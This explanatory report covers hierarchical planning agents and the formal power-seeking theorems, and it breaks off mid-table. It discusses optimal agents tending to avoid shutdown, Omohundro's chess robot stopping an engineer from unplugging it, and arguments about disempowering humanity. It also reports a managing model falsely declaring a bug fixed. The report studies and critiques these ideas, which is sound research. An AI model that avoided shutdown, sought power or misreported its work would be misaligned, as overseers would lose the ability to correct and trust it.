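# Instrumental subgoals chosen by high-level planners in hierarchical agents

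## How hierarchical agents divide planning from execution

A hierarchical agent is a computer system that makes decisions at two or more levels. A planner at the upper level, called the manager, picks a subgoal, which can be a state to reach, a change to bring about, or an instruction in words. An executor at the lower level acts for a short time to carry out the subgoal, and then the manager picks another. In a warehouse robot, for instance, the manager might pick "be at shelf 12" while the executor turns the wheels.

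Engineers split agents this way because long tasks are hard to learn or plan one small movement at a time. The manager then does nothing but choose intermediate aims. Some of these aims, such as having money, having spare computing power, or keeping several routes open, help with almost any final goal. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether managers tend to pick such aims whatever their task, and how much it would matter, given that the executor never looks more than a few steps ahead.

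### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world. An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations the world can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward (a number the agent receives after each action), and a discount factor (a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

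The discount factor is important in what follows because it sets how much delayed rewards count. At 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps late counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps late for about half of one percent. A low discount factor makes an agent short-sighted. An agent optimised only for reward within a short horizon is usually called myopic.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a good policy, a rule for picking an action in each state, by trial and error. Delayed rewards make this hard. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the learning algorithm has to carry a late reward back through the whole chain of actions before it strengthens the early action that earned it, which can take very long when the chain is long. Replacing hundreds of small decisions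 with a few long ones shortens the chain.

### Options, and decisions of unequal length

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave these long decisions their standard definition, as options. An option has three parts: the set of states in which it may start, the policy it follows while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open. A primitive action, which is a single action in the environment, counts as an option that lasts one step.

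The manager, in this framework, is a policy over options. It picks one, waits until it ends, and picks again. Its decisions last different lengths of time, so from where the manager sits the world is no longer an MDP. It is a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision leads to a next state after a variable delay. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP together with any fixed set of options forms such a process, provided the agent runs each option to its end. The best value the manager can get from state s is then

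V(s) = max over options o of E[ r + γᵏ V(s′) ]

where r is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, k is the number of primitive steps it takes, s′ is the state where it ends, γ is the discount factor and E stands for the average over chance. Except for the exponent k, this is the ordinary equation for an MDP.

That exponent determines how far ahead the manager looks. Because γ applies to every primitive step, at γ = 0.9 a reward that arrives after five ten-step options keeps only half a percent of its weight, the same as after fifty single actions. Hierarchy alone has not made this agent more far-sighted. A designer can instead apply the discount once per macro-step, which is one decision by the manager. The same reward then keeps 59% of its weight (0.9 to the fifth power), so the manager plans for rewards that a flat agent with the same discount factor would nearly ignore.

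Sutton and colleagues illustrate planning with options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A single move succeeds two times in three and otherwise slips in another direction. They wrote eight options by hand, two per room, each taking the agent to one of the room's hallways. When the goal was a hallway and the planner used single moves, correct value estimates spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. With the hallway options, every state in the grid had an accurate value after two rounds.

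In the next four-rooms experiment, the goal was in the middle of a room. With only hallway options, the planner could never fully solve the task because no option ended at the goal. The agent could only move between hallways and sometimes reach the goal by chance along the way. The subgoal space, the set of subgoals the manager can choose from, limits what the whole agent can achieve. In the four rooms this was a minor problem, and letting the planner choose single moves again fixed it.

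### The manager-executor loop

The options in the four rooms were supplied in advance. Six years earlier, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton had asked how an executor could learn to serve a manager. They modeled their system on a feudal estate, in which each manager has absolute power over the level below and answers to the level above. With two levels, the loop that descends from their work goes like this.

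1. The manager observes the state, often in coarser detail than the executor does.
2. It picks a subgoal from the subgoal space and passes it down.
3. The executor takes primitive actions for k steps, or until it reaches the subgoal.
4. The executor receives reward for reaching the subgoal, whether or not that helped with the task.
5. The manager receives whatever reward the task itself paid out in the meantime, and picks again.

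Under the principle Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, an executor that fails its subgoal gets no reward, even if its actions happened to satisfy the manager's own goal, and an executor that succeeds gets its reward even if the manager chose the wrong subgoal. This lets the lower level become competent long before the upper level learns to choose good subgoals. Under a second principle, information hiding, the executor cannot see the task its manager is trying to satisfy, and the manager cannot see how the levels below did the work.

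Dayan and Hinton tested their feudal system in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then into quarters of quarters. Managers at the middle levels could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, a method that learns an estimate of future reward for each action in each state, the feudal system started out slower and later learned much faster. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton warn that they had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the gap means little. The more informative result is that, by the end, the lower levels had learned to carry out large moves across the maze in general, including moves that didn't help find the current goal. A manager with a different aim could use these skills immediately.

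Reward hiding also means that the executor isn't trained to reject bad subgoals. Any judgement the agent makes about where it is heading comes from the manager. Some designers have relaxed this separation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of training an executor only on subgoals, which is that the executor disregards its effect on the task. In the paper's chatbot, the manager shapes each utterance as a whole, the executor picks the words, and both levels learn from the reward for the conversation.

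The feudal system wastes effort because the executor must learn to satisfy every subgoal its manager might set, sensible or not. Dayan and Hinton thought it more serious that a manager that sees only a coarse picture may lack the detail that determines what happens next, which can make its problem impossible to solve.

### Two current forms

In one current approach, both levels plan by searching with a world model (a learned model that predicts the results of actions) instead of following a trained policy. The manager in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) searches for a sequence of long, compressed actions that it predicts will end in a state matching an image of the goal. The first state along that predicted path becomes the subgoal, and a second planner with a short-range model searches for primitive actions that lead there. After the agent takes a few of these actions,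 both levels plan again. The manager minimizes distance to the goal and the second planner minimizes distance to the subgoal, with no task reward at either level. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks up to four such levels, each of which supplies subgoals to the one below.

In the other form, the manager is a language model that writes its subgoals as text. Developers call it an orchestrator and its executors subagents. *AOrchestra* (2026) gives the orchestrator two choices, to delegate or to finish with an answer. Each delegation specifies an instruction, the context the subagent sees, its tools and the model that runs it. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that proposes a milestone, breaks it into subtasks, hands these to executors and then decides whether to repeat the process. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent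 runs until it finishes or needs an adjustment from the orchestrator, which then takes back control. This makes each delegation look much like an option with its own stopping rule.

The subgoal space here includes almost anything that can be written in a prompt, even the creation of new executors. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system whose orchestrator creates its subagents at run time, each with its own role, model and tools. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developer Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 system.

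The parallel with the feudal loop is only partial. Kimi K2.5 was the only public industrial system in that survey whose developer disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, so many orchestrators in products may never have learned the manager's job from reward. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) argues that the role is foreign to current language models because they are trained to reason and act in a single session. On a toy set of five software problems, a managing model with direct access to the code solved at most one; it tended to read a file and declare the bug already fixed. Without access it solved two, and three when it could ask the executor for more information. Five problems are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a language model in the manager's role behaves like a trained manager. The subagents also differ from feudal executors,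 because each is usually a language model that can plan for itself and so may not be short-sighted.

### Instrumental subgoals

AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of a person going to a friend's house. Before taking any particular step, the person decides to put on shoes and catch the bus down the street. Catching the bus is an instrumental subgoal, chosen only because it helps to reach another goal. Putting on shoes is also a convergent subgoal, because it helps with many different final goals, such as going to the dentist or the bakery.

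Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that the same few means are worth pursuing for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so one can predict some of what an intelligent agent will do without knowing its final goals.

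Both men were reasoning about very capable agents that choose well, and neither offered an experiment. The thesis is also unsettled as philosophy. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's desires are random. Gallow found that rational choice then tends to favor certain options, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's present desires, but such a tendency is much weaker than a drive.

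Arguments about convergence often fail to distinguish subgoals that are merely necessary for a task, subgoals that are useful for many tasks, and subgoals that give an agent control over other people. A later example in Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, includes all three. It imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot's program needs a computer to run on, so getting one is merely necessary for the task. Money for chess books and tutors is useful for many tasks, since a robot that grew tomatoes could also use money. Stopping the engineer who intends to unplug the robot gives it control over another person. The differences are easy to miss because Omohundro derives all three subgoals from the same goal by the same reasoning.

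Necessity, convergence and control each require different evidence. An experimenter can test whether a subgoal is necessary by removing it and checking whether the agent can still do the task. Testing for convergence requires changing the final goal and checking whether the manager still picks the same subgoal. The evidence for control is that another party can no longer do something it could do before.

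The categories overlap. Reaching a hallway in the four-room grid is necessary for getting to the next room and useful for many trips, but it gives the agent no control over anyone. An orchestrator that starts forty subagents gains control over them, in a sense, but directing subagents is its job, and counting that as power-seeking would make every orchestrator power-seeking.

Sutton and colleagues wrote their hallway options by hand, and Dayan and Hinton's managers could choose only compass directions and a local search, so neither study could have shown a manager seeking resources it did not need. Evidence of that has to show what managers choose when several subgoals would work, whether they make the same choice when the task changes, and whether a short-sighted executor limits the result. If a manager plans ten subgoals ahead and its executor looks ten steps ahead, the executor still carries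 out a plan a hundred steps long, though some subgoals may be beyond its ability. Researchers have tested two countermeasures so far: judging whole sequences of subgoals instead of single ones, and restricting which subgoals the manager may choose.

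## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned informally about what a capable agent would find useful. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of that reasoning into theorems about Markov decision processes. The agents in these theorems have only one level, which chooses primitive actions, and they always follow an optimal policy for their reward function. In a hierarchical agent, a manager sets subgoals that an executor may fail to reach, so the theorems are a baseline for thinking about such agents and not direct evidence about them.

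### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their main example is a small world with a start state and three exits. One exit leads to a permanent shutdown state. The other two lead through doorways to a left room and a right room, and the agent cannot go back once it has entered. Each room has a lower and an upper spot. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay at the lower spot, but if it steps to the upper one, it must step back on the next move.

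Comparing these positions requires a list of everything the agent could do from each. The visit distribution supplies it. For a given policy and starting state, it records how much time the agent spends in each state x, with later visits counting for less:

f(x) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in x at step t)

At a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent in the shutdown state makes 10 discounted visits in total, all to that state. An agent that alternates between the two spots of the left room also makes 10, split into about 5.3 and 4.7. A policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore determines what value the agent can get from there, for any reward function.

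POWER, in capitals, is the formal measure. It averages the best achievable value over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

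Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent collects one state's reward forever, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the lower spot of the right room, the agent can stay put or move to the upper spot and stay there, so POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. The lower spot of the left room has a POWER of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can use the upper spot only every other step. As γ falls toward 0, this figure rises to 2/3, the same as in the right room, because an agent that cares only about its next step has the same choice in both rooms.

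An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition is relative, so staying alive with a few options seeks POWER compared with shutting down but may seek less than a third action.

### What "most" means

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal considered is to be in the shutdown state, the shutdown state has the most POWER. So Turner and colleagues used permutations to express the idea that some states give more power in general.

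The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions made by shuffling its values among the states. The small example has eight states, so a reward function with eight different values has an orbit of 40,320. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as its opposite is, not counting ties. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split is enough. A separate condition rules out the even split in general, which is that the larger side has an extra option that is uniquely best for at least one reward function.

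The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose some reward function makes the left room the better choice. Now exchange the rewards of each state on the left and its counterpart on the right. The agent can now collect on the right any rewards it could have collected on the left, with the same timing, so the swapped function makes the right room better. Different functions stay different after the swap, so each function that favors the left room is paired with its own function that favors the right.

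Some reward functions favor the right room both before and after the swap, so no reward function favoring the left offsets them. The paper gives no numbers for this, but suppose the left room's upper spot gives a reward of 1, the right room's upper spot gives 0.9, and everything else gives 0. A patient agent averages 0.5 per step on the left, where it has to keep stepping away, and 0.9 on the right. After the swap, it averages 0.45 on the left and 1 on the right.

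Proposition 6.9 generalizes the argument. Suppose the visit distributions available after one action contain a relabeled copy of those available after a second. For most reward functions, the first action then leads to at least as much POWER, provided the second offers no way back to the current state. The first action is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided the agent can reach the states that follow these two actions only by taking one of them. Both results hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1, although the advantage can vanish at 0. With a discount factor of 0, an agent at the start state compares only the rewards at the two doorways, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, each doorway is equally likely to have the higher reward.

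The proposition is weak because it requires the copy to match step for step, and few realistic environments are that regular. If the corridor to the right room were one square longer, the proposition would no longer apply, because an agent that discounts future reward might then have good reason to prefer the nearer room.

### Average reward and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing because it applies only to agents that maximize average reward per step over an endless future. For such an agent, the length of a corridor doesn't affect the average. The average depends only on the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state, and these shares together can be called a long-run outcome. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another set, and no other outcome worth choosing shares states with either. Then, for most reward functions, ending up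 in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the other.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. For most reward functions, staying in that state is not the best long-run outcome. If the state is an ordinary resting place, such as the center of a room, the agent may still pass through it. But an agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so it has to avoid that state if its best outcome lies elsewhere. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid being switched off.

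The small example has four states where the agent can stay forever, one of which is shutdown. With independent, identically distributed rewards, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best outcome at most a quarter of the time. In Pac-Man, the agent can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and only one by walking into the nearest ghost, so the imbalance is far greater, even though hardly any of the reward functions counted resemble the game's actual score.

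Real agents usually discount future rewards. POWER changes smoothly as the discount factor approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER when the discount factor is 1 also does so when it is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the matching claim about optimal actions to future work. They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, which they label an extrapolation.

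### When the powerful option is a detour

Being optimal does not by definition mean seeking POWER, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three long-run outcomes, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach two of the same three. With independent uniform rewards and a discount factor of 1, POWER is 3/4 at the northern state and 2/3 at the north-eastern one. Yet going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, when the best outcome is the one the agent can't reach from the north-east. Otherwise, the agent can reach the best outcome more directly by going north-east.

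The two measures can differ because POWER averages how much reward the agent can get, whereas the probability of being optimal measures how often an action is best. They agree when the agent chooses between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Irreversible choices often have this form. When the agent can easily change its mind later, there is less reason to expect it to acquire options in advance.

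POWER also assumes that the agent can use every option it has. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Their appendix describes a state with an astronomical number of actions, in which one action leads to one good place, one leads to another, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent can reach all three. An agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly know how to reach only the third, and would have more usable power in a state with two outcomes that are easy to find. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER relative to the policies an agent actually knows, which is the natural version for modeling the limits of an executor.

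### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

By 2022 Turner doubted that optimality was a good way to describe trained systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) say that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They add that they are speaking loosely when they treat a reward function as an agent's goal. They cite Turner's argument from the same year that reward changes a neural network during training, and so shapes its later behavior, but doesn't guarantee that the network will keep trying to maximize reward in unfamiliar situations.

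Retargetability replaces the assumption of optimality. A decision procedure takes some parameters, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favors A, some permutation of the parameters makes it favor B.

In a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings, set A contains death by ghost, and set B contains the other two, a cherry and an apple. The table lists all six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the endings, for an agent that picks the ending with the highest utility.

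| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Each assignment that leads to death can be turned into one that leads to the cherry and another that leads to the apple, so four assignments lead to survival and two lead to death.

The general theorem covers any procedure in which every parameter setting that favors A has n permutations that favor B, with no two of the resulting settings coinciding. In every orbit, at least n times as many settings then favor B as favor A. This answers a question the earlier paper left open, whether more permutations produce a stronger tendency. The theorem also covers procedures that maximize nothing, such as Turner and Tadepalli's example of one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number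 is 1. It does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its parameters, because that procedure is not retargetable.

### Montezuma's Revenge

To show how this might apply to learning agents, Turner and Tadepalli analyze Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that the game was a standard hard problem for reinforcement learning for years. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps.

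If an agent simply produces the final screen with the highest reward, counting the possible screens is enough to show that it tends to leave the first room. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because the agent can find new rooms, collect more items and earn different scores. If there are n times as many, at least n times as many permuted reward functions lead the agent to leave as to stay.

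Whether changing the reward can retarget a learning agent depends on how well the agent explores. Suppose the reward at the end of a game is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room whatever the weights are, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to the outside. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If such an algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room, the key there must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights would make the agent go for the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games with rare rewards, can probably reach much more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

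They suggest from this that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they become more capable, and that sufficiently capable ones will train agents that seek power under most reward settings. The first claim is plausible, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many different tasks. But the analysis of the game is semi-formal, and they call their extension to advanced real-world agents speculation. Retargetability is also a property of the training procedure rather than of the trained policy that seeks power, so applying the theorem to a particular system would require knowing what the same training would have produced with the rewards rearranged.

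The theorem's prediction also depends on what gets permuted. The game gives the player five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. If every first move except down led to death, a procedure that is retargetable over actions would tend to die, because four of the five actions are fatal. A procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes would tend to go down, because almost every outcome requires staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and also less useful in practice. This distinction needs care in hierarchical agents, because a subgoal is an action for the manager and an outcome for the executor.

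### Trained agents and unfamiliar situations

Training selects an agent's goal, so the goal isn't a random draw from all possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by defining the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns some goal from this set, and prove that in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

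Training rewards constrain how the agent values the situations it met in training, but many different valuations of new situations are consistent with those rewards. The counting argument can be applied again to those valuations. This makes the theory more realistic, but the result relies on what Krakovna and Kramar call simplifying assumptions, and the agent's behavior depends heavily on which compatible goal training produces. If that goal is more or less random, the agent can be expected to avoid shutdown, but if training favors goals that extend the designers' intentions to new situations, counting the compatible goals is a poor way to predict which one the agent will have.

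### Whether every permutation should count equally

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection most forcefully. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Permuting his values produces a man who values robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100. It doesn't follow that the first man could easily have turned out like the second, or that he is lucky he didn't. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do multiplies the permutations that favor crime, but his chance of becoming a criminal stays about the same.

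This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the theorems as forecasts. It applies equally to the n-fold version, because a larger n may only mean that there are more bad options to count. Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. They note that designers are more likely to specify some permutations than others, and that designers generally try to specify good rewards. But they argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

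*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a better justification for equal weights. If you know nothing about an agent's final goals, you have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, and treating all permutations alike expresses that ignorance. On this reading, the theorems give a starting expectation that we should revise using information about training. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

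How far to revise it is an empirical question. Thorstad expects capable systems trained on broad data to learn enough about human values to avoid the worst permutations, and reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because what a model writes when someone asks about an obvious atrocity is little guide to which intermediate steps an agent will take during a long task.

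### From open options to control over people

Even a perfect proof that agents keep their options open would fall well short of the conclusion many people draw from it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that agents will actually pursue power. Arguments about catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent could find power useful without pursuing it, just as most people would find more money useful but few rob banks, because they care about other things as well.

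Thorstad argues that the theorems support at most the weaker claims. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why a dangerous system might be hard to stop, but doesn't show that the system would set out to disempower anyone. Keeping options open doesn't obviously require disempowering people either. Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, observes that getting rid of people could reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer others to interact with.

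Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Tarsney, on the other side, also lists that question as unsolved, and illustrates it with friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to want the same toppings, and each would defer if anyone asked for something else. Each has complete power over the outcome, and nobody loses any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, and POWER alone gives no information about when that is the case.

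Thorstad's most inventive objection challenges the shutdown result itself by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms from the original example, and the options theorem now favors going there. If agents really would go, engineers have an easy way to retire them. But if a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, the number of states doesn't predict its choice, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

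The analysis of Montezuma's Revenge suggests a way to avoid this problem, though Turner and Tadepalli wrote it for another purpose. In that analysis, reward depends on a few features, such as which items the agent holds, and the permutations rearrange the weights of those features. If all of Dreamland's states have the same features, they count as a single outcome, no matter how many there are. But then the conclusion depends on which features the agent cares about, which the theorem doesn't determine. At a minimum, Dreamland shows that the tendency to avoid shutdown depends partly on how the modeler divides the world into states.

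### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, examined how much of the convergence claim holds under fewer assumptions. The agents in this work maximize expected utility in a finite decision tree instead of collecting discounted rewards. A position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome.

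Tarsney proves that if position X offers every lottery that position Y offers, and some others, an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose X than Y. If X extends the range in every direction, as a large supply of an all-purpose resource might, the agent chooses X with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach X. Survival comes close to fitting the first pattern, since a living agent could usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Gallow had complained that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies in part that the agent's willingness to run risks is a substantive prediction about behavior.

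In real choices, though, almost every action closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney therefore looks for a ranking of all possible positions that would predict what agents with unknown goals tend to choose, and proves that no such ranking exists.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and the other nine share the remainder equally. An agent that would be happy with anything except a single disaster prefers the first option, because it can rule the disaster out, while the second would leave a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead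 of 1/9. Neither option is more powerful in a way that predicts which one an agent will choose, unless you already know whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any agent that maximizes expected utility values absolute power at least as highly as any other position, and finds near-absolute power almost as attractive. If future systems get a realistic chance at something like it, instrumental convergence could predict a good deal about them, unless the drawbacks of seeking it are very large or they already expect to do well without it. Convergence may predict very little if many agents keep each other in check and seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having.

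## Applying the theorems when the actions are subgoals

Nobody appears to have published a power-seeking theorem for options or subgoals. Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that choose primitive actions, but a manager chooses only options or subgoals. The derivations below are original to this report except where a source is cited, and no reviewer has checked them. They treat the executor as part of the manager's environment, write out the manager's resulting decision problem, and check whether it meets the theorems' conditions.

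### The manager's decision process

Suppose an executor has finished learning, so that it always responds to a given subgoal in a given state with the same probabilities. To the manager it is then part of the environment, much as a lift is to a passenger who presses a button. The manager's decision process looks like this:

- The states are the starting state and every state in which an option can stop. States that the executor only passes through drop out, because the manager decides nothing there.
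- The actions in a state are the subgoals that the manager may choose there.
- The transitions are the probabilities P(s′, k | s, g) that the executor, given subgoal g in state s, stops in state s′ after k primitive steps.
- The reward for choosing g in s is the discounted reward that the executor collects on the way, averaged over chance.

The transitions depend on what the executor achieves, which may differ from what the manager ordered. If the manager picks "be on the roof" but the executor always gets stuck at a locked door on the fourth floor, then for the manager, "be on the roof" is an action that leads to the fourth floor.

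The manager's process is the semi-Markov process of Sutton and colleagues, whereas the theorems concern ordinary MDPs, in which every decision takes one step. If all subgoals run for the same number of steps c, the manager's process is an ordinary MDP with discount factor γᶜ. If their lengths differ but aren't random, one can add waiting states, so that a ten-step option passes through nine extra states that offer no choice. But the lengths then affect the visit distributions, so two sets of options match only if their lengths match too.

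All this assumes that the manager sees the full state. Dayan and Hinton's managers saw only a coarse version of it. The same subgoal may have different results in two situations that look alike to such a manager, so its process isn't Markov. Turner and colleagues leave partly observable environments to future work. An executor that is still learning creates a similar problem, because the same subgoal may later lead to a different state.

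### Checking the other conditions

The theorems require finitely many states and actions. The eight hallway options in the four rooms meet this condition. Written instructions with a length limit also meet it, though there are astronomically many of them. A planner that can pick any point in a continuous space of compressed states does not. Its designer could round the points to a grid, but the fineness of the grid would then affect the number of outcomes on each side, and the result depends on that number.

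The theorems also require reward to depend only on the state, and in the manager's process it often doesn't. Suppose two subgoals both end at the loading dock, but one route passes a charging station that gives a small reward. The manager prefers that route, even though any reward for being at the dock would be the same for both. The condition holds if the task gives reward only in states where options stop. Otherwise, one could add the reward collected so far to the state, making "at the dock with 3 points" a different state from "at the dock with 5". But the theorems permute rewards among all states, and half of those permutations would assign more reward to the state with 3 points than to the state with 5.

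Proposition 6.9 also has conditions on reachability. Its claim about POWER requires that the weaker action offer no way back, and its claim about optimality requires that no third route lead to the states reachable through either action. For a manager, only routes made of available subgoals count. If no option ends outside a room, the manager can't order a robot to leave it, even if the robot is physically able to walk back out. A small subgoal space can therefore make choices irreversible for the manager even when the environment allows them to be reversed, which makes the proposition easier to apply. A "return to base" subgoal that works everywhere has the opposite effect.

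Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount factor. Each of the manager's steps is a macro-step, so two states ten primitive steps apart can be one step apart for the manager. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95 per primitive step, the manager's discount factor for that macro-step is about 0.60, and the bound is about 0.40. If the designer instead applies 0.95 once per macro-step, the bound is 0.05.

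In the extreme case, the executor can take the agent to any state in one macro-step and keep it there. POWER is then already at its maximum, by another of their results. The manager can't gain power in such a world, but it can lose power by choosing a subgoal that gets the agent switched off or locked in. As executors improve, the concern may therefore shift from acquiring options toward protecting them, at least in models where the executor's abilities don't depend on resources the agent must first collect.

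### How subgoals create and destroy symmetries

The theorems rely on a symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of another, and dividing an agent into two levels can add or remove such symmetries. As the previous section noted, Proposition 6.9 stops applying if the corridor to one room is a square longer than the corridor to the other. But a manager that chooses between "go to the left room" and "go to the right room", and discounts once per macro-step, reaches either room in one decision. Its decision process doesn't include the extra square, so the proposition may apply again.

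Suppose an executor trained mostly in the east wing of a building with two identical wings, and it reaches 95% of its targets there but only 80% in the west. The manager's process then lacks the building's symmetry, because relabeling states cannot turn a 95% chance into an 80% chance. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make the similarity condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet. A learned executor is a likely source of such randomness because it will rarely perform equally well everywhere.

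Designers also change the number of outcomes when they decide which subgoals to offer. Thorstad's Dreamland is a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. It counts as one outcome if the designer offers "enter Dreamland" as a single subgoal, and as a thousand if the designer lists a thousand dream states as separate subgoals.

### The nearest published result

Tarsney's decision trees come closest to covering abstract actions, because a branch can represent a choice of any size. A manager's choice of subgoal becomes a choice node, and the executor's success or failure becomes a chance node. The agent cares only about final outcomes, so the model has no discounting or intermediate rewards. Turner similarly says that his own theorems never really depended on MDPs. His counting argument applies to any agent that maximizes expected utility over finite sets of lotteries.

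Tarsney proves that if the lotteries available after one choice include a relabeled copy of those available after another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to make the first choice. One might expect "more likely" when the first choice also offers something extra, but a counterexample rules that out. Translated into subgoals, it runs as follows. Sending the executor upstairs leads to outcome A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. Sending it downstairs opens a further choice between two subgoals:

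| Subgoal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
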